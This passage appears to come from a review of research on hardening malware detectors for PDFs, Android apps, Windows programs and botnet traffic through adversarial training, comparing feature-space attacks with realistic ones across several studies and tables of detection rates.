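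The team found only eight conserved features for SL2013, seven for Hidost and four for binary PDFrate. They then repeated the feature-space retraining with one extra condition, where x₀ is the original vector, x the altered one and S the set of conserved features:

xᵢ = x₀,ᵢ for every i in S

This condition raised SL2013's result from 62% to 87% and Hidost's from 70% to 100%. It also did less damage to accuracy on ordinary files. The team defined conserved features only for yes-or-no features, so there is no result for the numerical version of PDFrate.

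The effect of fixing a particular list of features is hard to predict. When the team fixed only the features related to JavaScript, as an expert might, EvadeML failed on every SL2013 test file but on only 53% of Hidost's. Hidost did better with nothing fixed (70%), even though a few correct rules should make the simulated attacker more realistic than none. Retraining results may therefore vary by many percentage points for reasons unrelated to realism.

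Standard statistical methods don't reliably find conserved features. One such method reduced SL2013 to eight features, only three of which were conserved. Malicious PDFs often lack an author's name, for instance, which helps a detector on past data, but an attacker can easily add one.

Conserved features alone are also not enough. EvadeML never evaded a detector that used only SL2013's eight conserved features, but that detector missed 11% of ordinary malicious PDFs at a setting that flagged 4% of harmless ones.

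### When the attacker uses a different attack

A defender rarely knows which attack to expect, so Tong and colleagues also tried other attacks on the hardened detectors. This time, feature-space retraining did better:

- **Improved mimicry:** this attack mostly evaded numerical PDFrate after retraining on EvadeML, but not after retraining in feature space.
- **MalGAN:** this attack had evaded most of the detectors that resisted EvadeML, but the versions retrained in feature space with conserved features fixed caught all of its vectors.
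- **Reverse mimicry:** this attack hides malicious code in a harmless PDF, and it evaded most of the detectors that resisted EvadeML. Hidost did almost 20 points better after feature-space retraining with conserved features fixed than a detector that used only those features.
- **A custom attack:** the team exploited a bug in the software that extracts PDFrate's features, which made it overlook the conserved ones. Numerical PDFrate caught 30% of these files after retraining on EvadeML and 100% after retraining in feature space.

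The custom attack reduced the detection rate of a detector that used only conserved features to 0%. Binary PDFrate still caught 98% of the files after feature-space retraining with those features fixed, so fixing them during training evidently doesn't make a detector depend on them alone.

These results are good evidence that hardening a detector against one real attack can leave it vulnerable to others. They are weaker evidence that feature-space hardening is safe, because nobody built PDFs for MalGAN, and neither reverse mimicry nor the custom attack adapts to the detector. An attacker who could probe the hardened detectors might evade them more often.

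### A gap of 96 points on Android

Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022), in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, applied the same method to Android malware, again with 40 malicious samples for retraining and 100 for testing. They used two feature-space attacks. The greedy search from the PDF study improves one randomly chosen feature at a time, and the other attack adds random noise until the detector makes a mistake. The table gives the share of altered apps that each detector caught in seven of the ten tests.

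| Detector | Real attack | No retraining (%) | Retrained on greedy search (%) | Retrained on noise (%) | Retrained on the same real attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Hides suspicious code | 65 | 80 | 69 | 90 |
| Drebin | Encrypts text | 80 | 78 | 85 | 92 |
| Drebin | Disguises permission requests | 42 | 53 | 55 | 88 |
| Neural network, Drebin features | Encrypts text | 84 | 84 | 83 | 84 |
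| Neural network, Drebin features | Disguises permission requests | 61 | 50 | 62 | 88 |
| MaMaDroid | Moves code at random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 77 |
| MaMaDroid | Moves code using statistics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96 |

The 96-point gap that the paper highlights comes from MaMaDroid, where training against either feature-space attack gave no protection against the real one. In the eight tests with Drebin's features, training against the better of the two feature-space attacks was 0 to 33 points less effective than training against the real attack.

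The MaMaDroid result depends on how crude the feature-space attacks were. The greedy search changed single values in steps of 0.01, so MaMaDroid's probabilities no longer added up to 1. The real attacks move parts of the app's code, so some probabilities fall while others rise. An attack that keeps the sums correct, like the one in Android HIV, might be a much better substitute for real attacks, but Berger and colleagues didn't test one.

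Retraining on the same real attack is also the most favourable case, and Berger and colleagues treat it as an upper bound. They tested how well training on each real attack helped a detector catch the others. Training Drebin on the text-encryption attack raised its detection of disguised permission requests by 9 points, less than the 11 and 13 points from the two feature-space attacks. Training it on the attack that hides suspicious code raised detection by 33 points. For the neural network, training on either of those real attacks lowered detection of disguised permission requests by 7 points. Differences of two or three points mean little with 100 test apps, but training on one real attack clearly didn't guarantee protection against others.

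### Full protection for botnets, none for Windows malware

Dyrmishi and colleagues found both extremes in one study. For botnet traffic, they used adversarial training, in which a neural network is trained on adversarial examples that are regenerated throughout the process. PGD produced only invalid vectors in their checks, yet training on them raised robust accuracy against FENCE to 100% for all three botnets. Training on FENCE examples did the same, but the resulting models ranked ordinary traffic less well. For Virut, the AUC was 79.96% before adversarial training, 78.75% after PGD training and 71.91% after FENCE training.

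FENCE edits feature vectors under constraints, so this experiment doesn't test protection against altered traffic. The 100% detection rate could also come from networks that flag almost everything, and the AUC can't rule this out because it doesn't depend on the detection threshold. Neris is the most informative case because its network went from 0% to 100% detection and kept an AUC above 97%, while the other two networks were poor detectors from the start.

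For Windows malware, the realistic attack was AIMED, which alters program files with a genetic algorithm and runs them in a sandbox to check that they still work. The team retrained the detector, a random forest, once on 1,500 adversarial examples from each attack.

| Retrained on | Robust accuracy against AIMED (%) | Time to make one example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.25 | |
| PGD | 76.83 | 0.002 seconds |
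| MoEvA2, constraints removed | 75.35 | Not given |
| MoEvA2 | 75.75 | 36 seconds |
| AIMED | 95.24 | 45.3 seconds |

PGD's gain was about six of the 1,069 test files. Using 6,000 feature-space examples instead of 1,500 made no noticeable difference. The main reason to train on feature-space attacks is speed. PGD was more than 20,000 times faster than AIMED, but MoEvA2 was almost as slow as AIMED and gave no protection.

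The team also had to make its PGD examples against a neural network, because PGD needs gradients and a random forest has none. If the forest already classified many of these examples correctly, adding them to its training data would have changed little. This is probably not the whole explanation, because MoEvA2 doesn't need gradients and training on its examples didn't help either.

### Do direction and size explain the difference?

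Dyrmishi and colleagues propose that unrealistic examples help if they move samples in the same direction as realistic ones and by a similar amount. Let δ be the change made by the unrealistic attack and δ* the change made by the realistic one. Cosine similarity compares their directions:

cos(δ, δ*) = (δ · δ*) / (‖δ‖ ‖δ*‖)

A value of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. The team measures size, which it calls aggressiveness, with the same relative distance as in its comparison of PGD and FENCE.

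They also tested text classifiers, where the unrealistic attack misspells words and the realistic one replaces them with synonyms. The last column of this table shows the protection gained from training on the unrealistic attack divided by the protection gained from training on the realistic one.

| Data | Cosine similarity | Size, unrealistic attack | Size, realistic attack | Share of the realistic attack's gain (%) |
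|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neris botnet | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 100 |
| Rbot botnet | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 100 |
| Virut botnet | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 100 |
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 31 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 24 |
| Windows malware, PGD | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | 3 |

The direction of the changes separates Windows malware from the other cases. But the two text attacks match at least as well in direction as those on Neris, and much better in size, yet training gave less than a third of the possible protection. The paper describes the botnet attacks as similarly aggressive because the absolute differences are small, although FENCE's changes were about four times as large as PGD's on Neris and Virut. Similar size therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for protection. The team also suggests that protection was weak for text because the misspelled examples covered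 a smaller part of the feature space than the synonyms did.

AIMED's average change size of 42.26 may also be misleading. The paper gives a standard deviation of 0 for that average and 629.34 for MoEvA2's average of 0.02. Sizes can't be negative, so a few thousand values that average 0.02 can't vary that much. The 629.34 probably belongs to AIMED. If so, a few extreme files raised AIMED's average, and its typical change was much smaller.

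The comparison covers only three kinds of data, with one realistic attack for each security task. The botnet detectors were neural networks trained on adversarial examples throughout, while the Windows detector was a forest retrained once. Any of these differences could have contributed to the results. Direction is worth checking before relying on examples that take little compute to generate, but the study doesn't show that it caused the results.

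### Realistic changes without real files

A defender may be able to get much of the benefit of realistic examples without building malware. In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) hardened a model that is part of a commercial antivirus product. The model reads reports of what a program does in a sandbox, such as which files it opens.

The team listed the changes an attacker could make without breaking a program. For example, an attacker can add entries to a report or replace a file name, but can't remove entries. A learning agent then looked for combinations of these changes that evaded the model, and the team retrained the model on the results for 15 rounds. They tested the final model with a newly trained agent, because the old one might have missed remaining weaknesses.

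| Training | Evasion with up to 1,000 changes (%) | Evasion with up to 2,000 changes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.8 | 80.2 |
| Gradient-based adversarial examples | 72.2 | 71.8 |
| Feasible changes only | 0.0 | 1.6 |

Accuracy on unaltered reports stayed at about 99% in all three cases. Training on gradient-based examples barely helped with the smaller limit, much like training on PGD examples for Windows malware.

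The agent edited reports rather than programs. Each program takes 150 seconds to run, so the team estimated that a full training session with real files would take about seven years instead of 45 hours. They checked by hand that the changes were possible on a few programs. They also argue that defenders have an advantage because they need only feature values that a working program could produce, not the program itself, which an attacker has to build.

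The 0% applies only to the listed changes, which the training and test agents shared. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues prove, almost directly from the definitions, that if the best possible agent evades the model on a share 1 − p of samples, the model is robust to those changes on the remaining share p. But nobody can be sure that a trained agent is the best possible one, and an attacker may find a change that the team left out.

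### Variety can matter more than realism

More recent Android experiments show how narrow the protection from real examples can be. Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, trained detectors on PGD, JSMA and two attacks that alter real apps. One of those is PK-Greedy, the code-copying attack by Pierazzi's team, and the other is EvadeDroid. These are the robust accuracies of a neural network with Drebin features when each attack could change up to 50 features:

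| Trained on | Against PK-Greedy (%) | Against EvadeDroid (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32.6 | 27.6 |
| JSMA | 59.3 | 48.4 |
| PK-Greedy | 63.6 | 0.3 |

Training on PK-Greedy gave the best protection against PK-Greedy but almost none against EvadeDroid. Training on JSMA, which doesn't produce apps, protected nearly as well against PK-Greedy and far better against EvadeDroid. With a limit of 80 changes, training on JSMA protected better against EvadeDroid (50.9%) than training on EvadeDroid itself did (17.7%).

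Training with JSMA doesn't work best for every detector, though. On a linear detector with the same features, it gave 0.4% robust accuracy against PK-Greedy, compared with 46.1% for training with PGD and 9.7% for training with PK-Greedy itself. But PGD training also lowered the linear detector's F1 score, which combines missed malware and false alarms, from 86.1% to 72.6%, whereas the neural network's performance on ordinary apps barely dropped.

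McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, offer a reason why real examples can protect so narrowly. They compared the code-copying attack by Pierazzi's team, which they call APG, with their own attack, REPLICANT. Both add code from the same stock of harmless fragments. APG always takes the most promising fragment, while REPLICANT learns by trial and error and so tries many more combinations. After 15 rounds of training, the two attacks had these evasion rates:

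| Detector | Trained on | Evasion by APG (%) | Evasion by REPLICANT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven | APG | 35.6 | 62.4 |
| Average of seven | REPLICANT | 16.3 | 9.9 |
| Random forest | APG | 7.8 | 77.4 |
| Random forest | REPLICANT | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Linear | APG | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Linear | REPLICANT | 10.1 | 9.8 |

The random forest learned to resist APG but remained vulnerable to other combinations of the same fragments. Both attacks use the same fragments, so the difference must come from how they choose among them. McFadden and colleagues attribute it to the greater variety of REPLICANT's examples. Variety might also explain why feature-space training sometimes protects more broadly than training on a real attack, since a feature-space attack can try combinations that a particular tool never produces. The study includes no feature-space training, so it doesn't test this. Training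 on REPLICANT also lowered the average F1 score in the first month of testing from 80.4% to 74.8%.

Even training on varied real examples protected mainly against the fragments the defender had used. In another experiment, the team hardened the detectors with only half of the fragments. REPLICANT evaded them 8.7% of the time when limited to the same half, and 91.3% of the time when it could use the full set.
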